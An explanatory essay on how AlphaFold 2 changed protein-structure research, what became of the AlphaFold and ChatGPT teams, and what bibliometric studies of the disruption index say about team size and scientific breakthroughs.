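AlphaFold 2 changed how experimenters work out protein structures. In X-ray crystallography, this is much easier when researchers can start from the known structure of a similar protein, a technique called molecular replacement. The similar protein usually has to share at least 30% of the target's sequence. Researchers can now start from an AlphaFold prediction instead, as Andrei Lupas did with a protein whose structure he had struggled to solve.

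Before AlphaFold 2's release, crystallographers used molecular replacement about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no close relative in the PDB than for other proteins. By early 2024 the gap was under ten points. Among structures solved by molecular replacement with a reported starting model, more than half of those without a close relative started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of the others. These reports leave little doubt that AlphaFold caused much of the change.

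AlphaFold 2 therefore made one step of the experiment easier, but researchers still have to grow the crystals. That may be one reason the total number of structures hardly changed.

Hill and Stein also studied research beyond structure determination. They used a curated list of about 547,000 important proteins, about 8% of which had an experimental structure before AlphaFold 2. A prediction added little for proteins that already had a structure but gave new information about the rest, so Hill and Stein compared how the number of papers about each group changed.

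After 2021, the number of papers about previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to the number about solved ones, and by 35 to 40% in 2024. The comparison doesn't show how much of this increase was extra research and how much was biologists switching proteins. The increase started from a low base, since the solved proteins had previously attracted at least nine times as many papers each.

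Andrea Pauli's laboratory, for example, studies how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. It had found a protein on the egg that was essential for fertilisation, but not how that protein recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted a structure for Tmem81, a protein that nobody had connected with reproduction. Pauli and her colleagues proposed that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins to recognise the egg, and their later experiments supported this.

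Hill and Stein found no similar increase in early drug research, measured by published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. The estimate is imprecise and excludes tests that drug companies keep private. One explanation is that researchers need to know what a protein does in a disease before they look for a drug to act on it, and they can't learn this from a predicted structure.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, asked whether experimenters had started choosing different proteins. They sorted the PDB's 245,396 entries into groups of similar proteins and called an entry novel if its group had no entries more than a year old. Before AlphaFold 2, the share of novel entries was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After its release the decline stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend.

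The change came mainly from papers that cite AlphaFold 2, but this doesn't by itself show that AlphaFold 2 caused it, because biologists who choose an unfamiliar protein have more reason to use the tool. Better evidence is that the decline stopped for proteins whose structures AlphaFold 2 predicts with confidence and continued for the others. Sun and colleagues still can't rule out effects from laboratories reopening after the pandemic or from other AI tools.

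Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists, using data on about 5 million publications, patents and protein structures. The AlphaFold 2 group submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures but published only 2.5% more papers. DeepMind cites this study as independent evidence of AlphaFold's benefits. The Innovation Growth Lab controlled the research, but Google DeepMind supported it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also warn that productive researchers may simply be more likely to adopt new tools.

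An increase of nearly half can be consistent with Hill and Stein's finding that the total barely changed, because Sun and colleagues found that papers citing AlphaFold 2 accounted for only about a fifth of new structures in 2024. That is about 20 of every 100 new structures. If AlphaFold 2 raised those researchers' output by 45%, they would have produced about 14 without it, and the total would have been 94 instead of 100. That difference would be hard to see in the yearly counts.

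### What "solved" leaves out

CASP co-founder John Moult said in 2020 that AlphaFold had largely solved structure prediction, by which he meant the problem that CASP tests. In August 2026 he told Scientific American that a "whole string" of related problems "certainly aren't fully solved yet".

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape, not the steps by which the chain folds into it, although people often say it solved the protein folding problem. The movements in its structure module don't resemble real folding. Biologists who study why some proteins misfold, as happens in Alzheimer's disease, therefore still need to investigate the folding process.

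Proteins with few known relatives remain difficult for AlphaFold 2 because it relies heavily on alignments. The database includes predictions for such proteins, so not all of its 260 million predictions are reliable. Kahn reports that about 36% of the predictions for human proteins are high-confidence, compared with 73% for the bacterium *E. coli*. Some of the low scores reflect stretches of protein that have no fixed shape, and so no single correct structure to predict.

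AlphaFold 2 has trouble with the moving parts of proteins, even when its prediction looks good. Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 predictions with experiments and estimated that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold 2 had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place (cited in Hill and Stein). AlphaFold 2 also usually predicts a protein in its default state, but many proteins change shape when they bind to something. A drug designer may need the structure with a particular drug attached, which an experiment can determine.

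**Complexes**, in which several molecules join together, are another gap. In 2026 EMBL-EBI and its partners used AlphaFold 2 and an extension of it, AlphaFold-Multimer, to predict pairs of proteins for 2,812 viruses. They obtained 8,028 high-confidence pairs, which gives virologists an average of fewer than three per virus to work from. Nobody knows how many pairs exist, so the share that was missed is unknown. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins interact with DNA and potential drugs, but Moult still lists binding and changes in shape among the unsolved problems.

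### From a million users to more than a billion

ChatGPT reached its first million users in five days. OpenAI reached 1 billion active users three years and eight months after launch, according to a Korean news report that also lists other milestones (문, 2026, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*). Search Engine Journal's figures for 2025 come from a study that OpenAI's economists co-wrote. The most recent figures are OpenAI's claim of more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*) and DoNews' report of more than 1.2 billion weekly active users and more than 100 million paying users for ChatGPT (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*).

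| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 100 million | 문 |
| August 2024 | 200 million | 문 |
| February 2025 | 400 million | Search Engine Journal |
| July 2025 | 700 million | Search Engine Journal |
| February 2026 | 900 million | BNN Bloomberg |
| December 2026 | 1.2 billion | DoNews |

All these numbers come originally from OpenAI. The table omits the billion active users that OpenAI announced in July 2026 because that figure includes users of its other products, such as Codex. Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Facebook opened in 2004 and passed a billion in 2012, so BNN Bloomberg's figure of six years is too low.

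About one in twelve weekly ChatGPT users now pays, according to Faisal's calculation from OpenAI's figures (*ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). The count of paying users includes business subscriptions.

The 30 or so people who built ChatGPT deserve only part of the credit for this growth. Its users in 2026 talk to much stronger models than GPT-3.5, and a far larger company makes and runs them. The original group's work better explains the first few months, when ChatGPT reached about 30 million users.

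OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard studied 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to July 2025. As Tech Digest reported, 77% were about finding information, getting practical guidance or writing. The share about finding information rose from 14% to 24% in a year, so people increasingly used it for things they might otherwise have looked up on Google. By July 2025, users sent 18 billion messages a week, about 26 each.

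Those results show what people do with ChatGPT, but not whether it benefits them. Hill and Stein could compare proteins that gained a structure from AlphaFold 2 with proteins that already had one. A sample of ChatGPT conversations has no such comparison group because it includes only people who used ChatGPT.

### Why so few people could reach so many

A small software team can reach as many people as a large one, provided that someone pays for the computers and people find the program easy to use. If 20 people design a better microscope, they need a factory to supply three million users, but a copy of a program costs almost nothing. This is equally true of a program that 2,000 people wrote, so the wide use of AlphaFold 2 and ChatGPT isn't evidence that small teams do better work.

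AlphaFold 2's code and its database show how much ease of use matters. To run the code, a biologist needs a suitable computer, large sequence databases and the skill to install everything. This suited specialists, who could also run the code on proteins they had designed. The AlphaFold database requires only a web browser and the name of a protein, because DeepMind had already predicted the structures. At a minute per protein, predicting 200 million structures would have taken one GPU about 380 years. A company with thousands of chips could do it in months, and nobody else had to repeat the work.

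DeepMind called the database's launch "a tipping point" in AlphaFold's adoption. The claim is hard to test because the code and the first predictions came out in the same month, but it fits the number of users, most of whom can't be specialists in protein structure. The users DeepMind cites include Alper and Taner Karagöl, two undergraduates in Turkey who taught themselves structural biology from online AlphaFold tutorials and have published 15 papers.

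ChatGPT's web page made GPT-3.5, which mostly developers had used until then, available to the public, much as the database made AlphaFold 2's predictions available to biologists. But ChatGPT cost far more to give away. Once DeepMind had stored a prediction, each download cost almost nothing, whereas ChatGPT has to compute every answer afresh. Even at a tenth of a cent per message, 18 billion messages a week would cost $18 million, or more than $900 million a year. The group that built ChatGPT could not have offered it free to so many people without money from OpenAI's investors.

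Alphabet could easily afford to give AlphaFold 2 away, but gave up the chance to charge for it. Scientific American reported that Hassabis's decision to make it free had caused friction inside Google, because it brought the company prestige but little direct revenue.

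## What became of the two teams after their success

Google responded to ChatGPT by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in April 2023. The combined laboratory's main job was to build Gemini, a family of language models meant to compete with OpenAI's. AlphaFold's builders remained a separate team there for a while and built one more major system. OpenAI kept developing ChatGPT with several times as many people.

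### AlphaFold 3 and Isomorphic Labs

In 2021 Alphabet founded Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of AlphaFold and that Hassabis also runs. It has partnerships with the drug makers Novartis and Eli Lilly. DeepMind and Isomorphic have since shared the work on AlphaFold, and *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) lists core contributors from both.

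The AlphaFold 3 paper has 48 authors, 14 more than the AlphaFold 2 paper. Nineteen people are on both, including 14 of the 19 equal contributors to AlphaFold 2, so most of the core team was still working on AlphaFold more than three years after CASP14.

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 2's structure module was poorly suited to this because it described a molecule as a set of amino acids, each with its own triangle of backbone atoms. Abramson and colleagues replaced it with a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators. They added random noise to the true positions of atoms and trained the network to recover them. To make a prediction, the network starts from random positions and removes the noise in steps, which works for the atoms of any molecule.

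The new design also introduced a fault, which was that it produced compact shapes for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. Diffusion models tend to generate plausible detail even where there is nothing to predict. The team greatly reduced the problem by adding predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer to the training data, since that program usually represents such stretches as long, loose loops.

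Abramson and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on 428 structures of proteins with a small molecule attached. The usual programs for this task, called docking tools, start from the protein's solved structure, which a researcher with a new protein wouldn't have. AlphaFold 3 received only the protein's sequence and the small molecule's chemical formula, and was still far more accurate. It beat specialised programs in all but one of the paper's categories. On RNA, it did worse than the best CASP entry of 2022, which had help from human experts.

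In 2024, then, the team was still producing first-rate work, and it had replaced parts of its own prize-winning design to do so.

### The end of the dedicated team

DeepMind still referred to an AlphaFold team in November 2025, when Hassabis, Jumper and two colleagues signed DeepMind's five-year review on the team's behalf. Early in 2026 Jumper and Jonas Adler, the second author of the AlphaFold 3 paper, moved to Code Strike, a group Google had formed to make its AI better at programming and catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic after nearly nine years, as Singh reported in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Adler and Alexander Pritzel, the third author of the AlphaFold 2 paper, decided to join him there.

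On 29 July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Most of the original authors had moved to other work over the previous year, and almost a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. If that share holds for the 33 DeepMind authors on the *Nature* paper, about eight had left. Others went to Isomorphic Labs or to projects on Gemini, enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*.

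The AlphaFold team probably shrank gradually rather than through a single decision. A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. The company attributed them to its evolving scientific priorities, according to 凤凰网's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026).

A week after the report, Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day. He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who also co-wrote the AlphaFold 2 paper, took over, with responsibility for Gemini (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). The AlphaFold 2 team had worked under a chief executive who followed its scores and told it when to change tactics, and a new team at DeepMind couldn't count on the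 same attention.

Pushmeet Kohli, who founded and leads DeepMind's science group, told the *Financial Times* that for nine years the plan had been "to focus on grand challenges", with a concrete goal for every project, but "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind now also builds general systems based on Gemini, which are meant to help scientists and eventually automate parts of their research.

### A finished job or an abandoned method

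John Moult, who co-founded CASP, was not surprised by the break-up. He told Scientific American that DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success, and had succeeded. "What's the next mission?" he asked. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group pioneered some of the methods that AlphaFold built on, said she would have done exactly the same. Moult doubts that the break-up will slow other researchers' work. In 2024 DeepMind gave academic researchers AlphaFold 3's trained network and the code for making predictions, and independent groups have since built their own versions.

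DeepMind could have accepted Moult and Marks's good case against spending more years on AlphaFold and still given the team that built it another hard scientific problem. Google instead moved Jumper to a group that was trying to catch up with rivals in coding, and he resigned within months.

The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* takes a harsher view, arguing that the laboratory best known for deep science is now organising itself around the same language-model race as everyone else, and that an "AI scientist" is a vaguer goal than folding a protein. The vagueness is a practical problem because it makes progress harder to judge. The AlphaFold 2 team could settle an argument by comparing two scores, but it is hard to think of an equally simple test for a system meant to help every kind of scientist.

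DeepMind says it is building general systems in addition to organising researchers around single problems, so The Decoder overstates the change when it concludes that DeepMind is abandoning its old approach. Several of AlphaFold's authors moved to other single-problem projects, such as nuclear fusion. DeepMind also still releases specialised scientific models, including a new one for gene prediction in November 2026, according to *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model* (Dotson, 2026).

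Ending the AlphaFold team is therefore easy to defend, but whether DeepMind was right to rely less on such teams is harder to judge. That depends on how its other dedicated teams did, and AlphaFold was the most successful of them, so it wasn't typical. The loss of people is clearer. An employee told the *Financial Times* that Jumper, Adler and Pritzel had been core members of the company and that their departures had surprised colleagues.

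### From 30 engineers to 130

OpenAI's product division grew from about 30 engineers in the summer of 2022 to 130 in November 2023. Evan Morikawa, who managed about half of them, told Gergely Orosz that OpenAI had tried to keep working like a small group. The engineers, designers, product managers and main researchers on ChatGPT continued to work closely together, and in May 2023 OpenAI put engineering, product and design under one leader, Peter Deng.

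OpenAI started its API in 2020 the same way it later started ChatGPT, with a handful of engineers and a new code repository. Morikawa called this the "fractal startup" approach and expected the company to use it for every new kind of product. But this was a way to start products, and OpenAI's research did not stay small. By late 2023 the company had separate teams to pretrain GPT-4, fine-tune it, align it with human intentions, and make it handle images and speech.

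### How many people made o1

OpenAI's next big advance was o1, which it released in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to work through a problem in steps before answering. Ashvin Nair, who worked on it, told the podcast Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025) that researchers at OpenAI had believed for years that reinforcement learning would eventually lead to much greater intelligence. In 2023 they used it on a fairly small model, which then reasoned with unusual accuracy and did surprisingly well at mathematics. OpenAI then put more and more computing power and people into the idea.

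Nair said on the podcast that the original o1 had about 50 to 100 contributors. He had lost track of the later number, which grew as the next model, o3, became a product and more people worked on matters such as safety. The podcast's description has the reasoning team growing from a dozen people to more than 300, but those figures aren't comparable. The dozen were apparently the people in a video about o1 that the host had seen, much as Jumper's small team was the people in a photograph.

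OpenAI published a more exact record of who worked on o1. The research section lists 21 foundational contributors, 7 leaders and 47 core contributors, a total of 75, which fits Nair's estimate. Another 93 contributors bring the research total to 168. The whole page lists 235 different people, including safety staff, programme managers and executives. OpenAI also thanks everyone else at the company, including the recruiting and finance teams, and says that the whole company contributed.

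| System | Year of paper or release | People credited by name |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 1 | 2020 | 19 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2021 | 34 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 2024 | 48 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 |
| ChatGPT | 2022 | 87 |
| o1 | 2024 | 235 |

Part of OpenAI's increase comes from more generous credit. OpenAI didn't name its infrastructure teams in the GPT-3 paper, but on the o1 page it names even the people who organised outside testing. Still, o1's 21 foundational contributors alone roughly match AlphaFold 2's whole core team, and its 75 researchers and leaders are more than twice the 30 or so people who built ChatGPT. OpenAI used a larger group to finish o1, though a small group may have found the idea behind it.

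The o1 list also shows how far the ChatGPT group had dispersed within two years. It includes about a third of the 87 people thanked for ChatGPT and six of the twelve who probably trained the chat model. Of those six, only Shengjia Zhao is listed as a foundational contributor.

Nair has since moved to Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. He likes that its product staff sit right next to its machine-learning researchers. They update the code-completion model about every two hours, based on how users respond. He found it very hard to imagine OpenAI doing this, because its product people and reinforcement learning researchers were on different sides of the organisation. Morikawa had said OpenAI was trying to avoid that separation. The interviewer objected that code completion uses a smaller, simpler model. Nair had also been at Cursor for only three months, so he may have been comparing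 OpenAI with a new employer at its most appealing.

### Where the builders went

John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024. About six months later he joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had left OpenAI in May 2024. Sutskever co-founded the start-up Safe Superintelligence, and Leike joined Anthropic. Liam Fedus left in 2025 and co-founded Periodic Labs, which applies AI to physics and chemistry.

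Zhao went to Meta, which made him chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratory in July 2025. That month, Zuckerberg told analysts that small teams of highly talented people do the best frontier research. Meta was trying to assemble such a team from people who had already succeeded elsewhere.

Google had tried something similar with Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer who had left when Google wouldn't release his chatbot. It reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him back from Character, and he became a co-leader of Gemini. He announced his move to OpenAI a day before Jumper announced his own departure, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. In April 2026 Anthropic had paid $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, a biotech start-up with fewer than ten employees. That is more than $40 million per employee, although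 the price also covered whatever technology the company had.

Oriol Vinyals, another author of the AlphaFold 2 paper, left Google in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop with Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le. The company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. If it succeeds, a group as small as AlphaFold 2's core team could test far more ideas than people can now test by hand. The group would also need far more computing, since most of the computing used for AlphaFold 2 probably went to ideas that failed. Google has invested in Discovery Loop and will supply its computers.

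## What studies of many teams say about size and breakthroughs

Investors in Discovery Loop and other small laboratories are betting that a few talented people can outdo a big organisation. Two successes, AlphaFold 2 and ChatGPT, can't show whether that is generally true. Studies that sorted tens of millions of papers by number of authors have reached opposite conclusions.

### Why size might help or hurt

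The usual argument for small teams is that they need less communication. A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. Fifteen people, roughly the size of AlphaFold 2's core team, make 105 pairs, while 300 people, roughly OpenAI's staff when it released ChatGPT, make 44,850. Each person has 14 colleagues to keep up with in the smaller group and 299 in the larger one.

Big organisations avoid most of this by dividing into groups. If 300 people form 20 groups of 15, and only the group leaders talk to other groups, there are 2,100 pairs inside the groups and 190 pairs of leaders, about 5% of the 44,850 pairs possible among 300 people. But an engineer in one group may never hear of an idea in another that would have made her own idea work. That could have hurt AlphaFold 2, whose parts contributed much more together than tests of single parts suggested.

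Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, drew further reasons from earlier research about groups. People in large groups come up with fewer ideas, recall less of what they have learned, reject outside views more often and tend to neutralise each other's opinions. A large team also needs a steady supply of money and successes to keep going, so it may prefer safe projects.

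The main argument for large teams is that modern research needs more knowledge than one person can hold. As a field grows, newcomers have more to learn before they can add anything, so they specialise more narrowly. A problem that spans several specialties then needs several people. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) makes this case, citing the economist Benjamin Jones on the burden of knowledge. Some projects also need more people and equipment than a small group has.

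Both arguments can be right. A team should then grow until the extra coordination needed for another member would outweigh the knowledge or labour they add, but we can't work out that size from either argument. To find it, researchers need a way to measure how much a piece of work changed its field.

### An index built from citations

Citation counts don't measure this well, as Wu and colleagues showed with two physics papers that had received similar numbers of citations. One, from 1987, started a new line of research. It introduced a model of self-organised criticality, which describes how systems such as sandpiles drift towards a state where a small disturbance can set off a large avalanche. Most later papers on the subject cite it and none of the work it built on. The other, from 1995, confirmed an old idea. It reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that Bose and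 Einstein had predicted in the 1920s. Later papers nearly always cite it together with Bose, Einstein and other predecessors.

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith turned this difference into a number in 2017. Their disruption index, which they designed for patents, is:

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite at least one reference but not the paper. The index runs from −1, when all of these later papers cite both the paper and its references, to 1, when all of them cite the paper and none of its references. Researchers call work near 1 disruptive and work near −1 developing. Wu and colleagues calculated 0.86 for the criticality paper and −0.58 for the condensate paper.

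Suppose 60 later papers cite a new paper but none of its references, 20 cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and 20 cite only the references. The index is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.40.

Now suppose the same discovery had been published with a longer reference list. The same 80 papers still cite it, but 20 of the 60 that had counted as citing it alone also cite one of the added references. Other papers cite the added references but not the discovery, so the number of papers that cite only the references rises from 20 to 120.

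| Later papers that cite | Short reference list | Longer reference list |
|---|---|---|
| The paper alone (N_F) | 60 | 40 |
| The paper and a reference (N_B) | 20 | 40 |
| Only a reference (N_R) | 20 | 120 |
| Disruption index | 0.40 | 0 |

The score has dropped from 0.40 to 0, although the discovery is the same.

Most papers score very close to zero. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, traced this to the most-cited work on each paper's reference list. For the median paper, that work has 119 times as many citations as the paper itself, which makes N_R much larger than the other two numbers. A high score therefore means that a paper has displaced its best-known predecessor, "much like light bulbs replacing candles". Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA displaced a rival three-stranded model and scores 0.96. The human genome paper, which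 came from an enormous collaboration and built on their discovery, scores −0.017.

### The case for small teams

Wu and colleagues collected more than 65 million papers, patents and GitHub software projects from 1954 to 2014. For software, they treated copying another project's code as a citation. They compared team sizes using only works that had been cited, which left about 24 million papers, 2.5 million patents and 26,900 software projects.

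Average disruption fell as teams grew, for papers, patents and software alike. As teams went from one person to 50, it fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Among papers with a single author, 8.6% were in the most disruptive 5% of all papers, compared with 1.4% of papers with ten authors. However, papers with ten authors were more likely to be highly cited.

One explanation is that small teams more often built on older, less popular work, while large teams built on recent successes. The people in small and large teams might also differ, so Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists' work in teams of different sizes. In a 2017 version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, they reported that nearly two thirds of the effect remained in this comparison, even after allowing for the subject of each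 paper.

Wu and colleagues argued that science needs both small and large teams, because large teams develop what small ones start. In the 2017 version of their paper, small teams funded by major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. Smaller teams were more disruptive in 90% of disciplines, but engineering and computer science were consistent exceptions. Researchers in those two fields publish much of their work at conferences, and the database left out conference papers, so the study provides the least evidence about computer science, the field that produced ChatGPT and much of AlphaFold 2.

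### Five years or twenty

Critics soon pointed out that teams, reference lists and the number of papers published have all grown since the 1950s. If growth in the literature lowers the disruption index, large teams will look less disruptive partly because more of them are recent. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli corrected for this in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) and found that disruption rose slightly with team size. The difference between teams of 2 and 25 authors was 0.09 of a standard deviation, which they called "at the level of noise".

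Lingfei Wu, the first author of the 2019 study, answered the next year with two new colleagues in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). They noted that the critics had counted only the citations each paper received in its first five years. Small teams' papers tend to be cited later. When Lin, Li and Wu ran the critics' model on 1.9 million papers, the effect of team size was positive with five years of citations, as the critics had found, but negative with ten years or more. Those groups of papers came from different years, so the team also measured 676,831 papers from 2005 after five years and again after twenty. The effect again turned from positive to negative, which is good evidence that the length of time matters.

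*Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2025) tested how much the answer depended on such choices. Leibel and Bornmann listed the decisions on which the two sides differed, such as how long to count citations and whether to compare authors with themselves, added several versions of the index, and ran all 320 combinations on the same 108,322 papers. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 combinations and significantly more disruptive in 38. A researcher could therefore have reached either conclusion with methods that were already published.

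Leibel and Bornmann then dropped the combinations they considered hardest to justify, including all those with a five-year limit. Of the 60 that remained, 58 favoured small teams and none significantly favoured large ones. But the effect was tiny. Going from two authors to seven lowered the expected score by about 5% of a standard deviation. Who the authors were mattered about six times as much by that measure, since the gap between a typical author and one more disruptive than 90% of authors was 30% of a standard deviation.

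Even the small effect might not come from team size. Leibel and Bornmann pointed out that small teams may be more common in places whose policies support risky research. Most of the papers they studied also came from biology and medicine.

### The case for large teams

In about 47 million publications, Huang and Xie found that larger teams cite more references and that the index falls steeply as reference lists get longer, until it levels off near zero at around 30 references. To test whether this decline came from the way the index is calculated, they shuffled the links in the citation network, which removed any information about which papers were disruptive. About 85% of the decline remained, which suggests that the calculation accounts for most of it.

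They then deleted references at random from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of single authors, and recalculated the index. Disruption now rose with team size, whether they counted citations for 2 years, for 30 years or without limit.

Deleting references at random may correct too much. An author who cites only 12 works will almost always include the most important predecessor, but a list of 30 cut at random to 12 keeps it only 40% of the time. When that predecessor is deleted, later papers that cite both works no longer lower the paper's score, so a large team's work can look more independent than it was. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which predecessors remain, and they present the exercise as a check on the index, not as proof that adding people makes research more disruptive.

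They also proposed a new index, 1D, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. The average score rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They compared 1D with the standard index by checking how often each scored a prize-winning paper above an ordinary one. For Nobel papers, 1D did so 98% of the time and the standard index 73%.

Their simplest evidence, which doesn't depend on an index, is that Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, while papers from the same broad fields and decades had 2.22. A few huge collaborations can raise an average like this, since one paper with 1,000 authors in a set of about 470 would add about two. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that breakthroughs come mainly from people working alone or in pairs.

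### The replies to Huang and Xie

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They recalculated the scores of the 1995 condensate paper, which won a Nobel Prize for extending another group's discovery from one kind of atom to another. The standard index gave −0.55, but 1D gave 0.61, as if the paper had displaced earlier work.

A little-known reference can hardly lower a famous paper's 1D score. Suppose 1,000 later papers cite the famous paper, and only 100 papers have cited one of its references. At most 100 papers can cite both, so the score against that reference is at least (900 − 100) / 1,000 = 0.8. Most reference lists contain a few famous works and many obscure ones, and 1D weights them equally, so the obscure ones largely determine the average. Lin, Yang and Wu found that 106 of the 107 Nobel papers with negative scores on the standard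 index had positive scores on 1D.

They also compared papers with the same number of references. Teams, especially those of ten or more, were still more likely than single authors to produce papers among the 5% that most strongly develop existing ideas. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing ideas, but it doesn't show that large teams disrupt less, because they could be common at both ends of the scale, as Nobel papers are.

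The most useful outside test came in November from Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*. They tested eight indices on 10.7 million papers, including five sets of honoured work, to see whether each index could pick out the honoured papers and do so better than a plain citation count.

No index passed both tests. The standard index ranked an honoured paper above an ordinary one 47% of the time on average, slightly worse than chance. 1D did so 88% of the time, but citation count alone reached 95%, and adding 1D to it brought almost no improvement. 1D also gave review articles, which summarise other people's work, higher disruption scores than original research.

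These results suggest that 1D may largely measure how much a paper is cited. Both sides agreed that large teams' papers collect more citations, so Huang and Xie's conclusion may partly restate that. Zhou and colleagues admit that the comparison is a little unfair to every index, because prize-winning papers are so heavily cited that a simple citation count is hard to outperform.

### What is still in dispute

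The two sides still disagree about whether the length of a reference list distorts the results or is part of what they want to measure. Leibel and Bornmann give the example of the 2005 paper that introduced the h-index, a measure of a scientist's output. The paper launched a new area of research but cited only six works. Someone with a new idea may have few predecessors to cite. If small teams' lists are shorter for that reason, adjusting for length removes a real difference along with the false one.

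Other critics reject the whole approach. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larregue and Gingras (2026) argue that a better formula won't help because nobody has clearly said what the index is supposed to measure. They want researchers to define innovation before trying to measure it, and they oppose using the index to set policy.

A team's make-up may also matter more than its size. *Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation* (2026) reports that teams whose members come from separate research communities score higher, and that this advantage grows with team size. Its published estimates imply that the penalty for size disappears in teams about 1.8 standard deviations more diverse than average. The study uses the same disputed index, so the same doubts apply.

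In the analyses that use the standard index and correct for other differences, team size has only a small effect, whether positive or negative. This is weak evidence for deciding how big a laboratory's teams should be. The 2019 finding is much less certain than its popularity suggests, and Huang and Xie's opposite finding is not much more certain.

### Applying the averages to two industrial projects

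Even if the dispute were settled, the result would apply only weakly to AlphaFold 2 and ChatGPT, because the studies use "small" for much smaller teams. Teams of one to ten people wrote 98% of the papers that Wu and colleagues compared, and Huang and Xie put every paper with ten or more authors into a single group. AlphaFold 2's core team of 15 to 20 and ChatGPT's of about 30 would both count as large. The studies mostly compare two people with eight, while Zuckerberg's argument for small teams compares a few dozen with several hundred.

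The small teams in these studies also worked under very different conditions from DeepMind's group. The 2017 version of Wu and colleagues' study describes the disrupters as "bold, broke, solo investigators and small teams", while DeepMind's group had years of funding, Google's chips and a thousand colleagues.

ChatGPT has no score because OpenAI announced it on a web page and published no paper with a reference list. The InstructGPT paper has a reference list, but a score for it would measure the training method, which OpenAI had published months before the launch. ChatGPT was important because people used it. The free website had a million users, but the index counts only citations among researchers.

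AlphaFold 2 does have a paper, with tens of thousands of citations, but its disruption score would be hard to interpret. A biologist who uses a predicted structure has good reason to cite the AlphaFold paper but little reason to cite the neural network research behind it. That would raise the score, making the paper look disruptive because many people use it as a tool.

In the everyday sense of "develop" and "disrupt", AlphaFold 2 has as much in common with the condensate paper as with the sandpile model. DeepMind solved a problem that biologists had worked on for decades, using their data, and proved it in a contest they had set up. About a fifth of the Nobel papers that Lin, Yang and Wu examined have negative disruption scores, so work of this kind can also be a breakthrough. Even if small teams do disrupt, that rule might not apply to such work.

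### The projects that nobody writes about

People ask how small teams made AlphaFold 2 and ChatGPT because both succeeded. Looking only at successes leaves out the small teams that failed, so these two cases can't show how often small teams succeed.

Suppose a laboratory starts 40 projects with small teams and 10 with large ones. One in 20 of the small-team projects succeeds, and one in 10 of the large-team projects. The laboratory gets two successes from small teams and one from a large team. Someone who looked only at the successes would conclude that small teams do better, although a large team was twice as likely to succeed.

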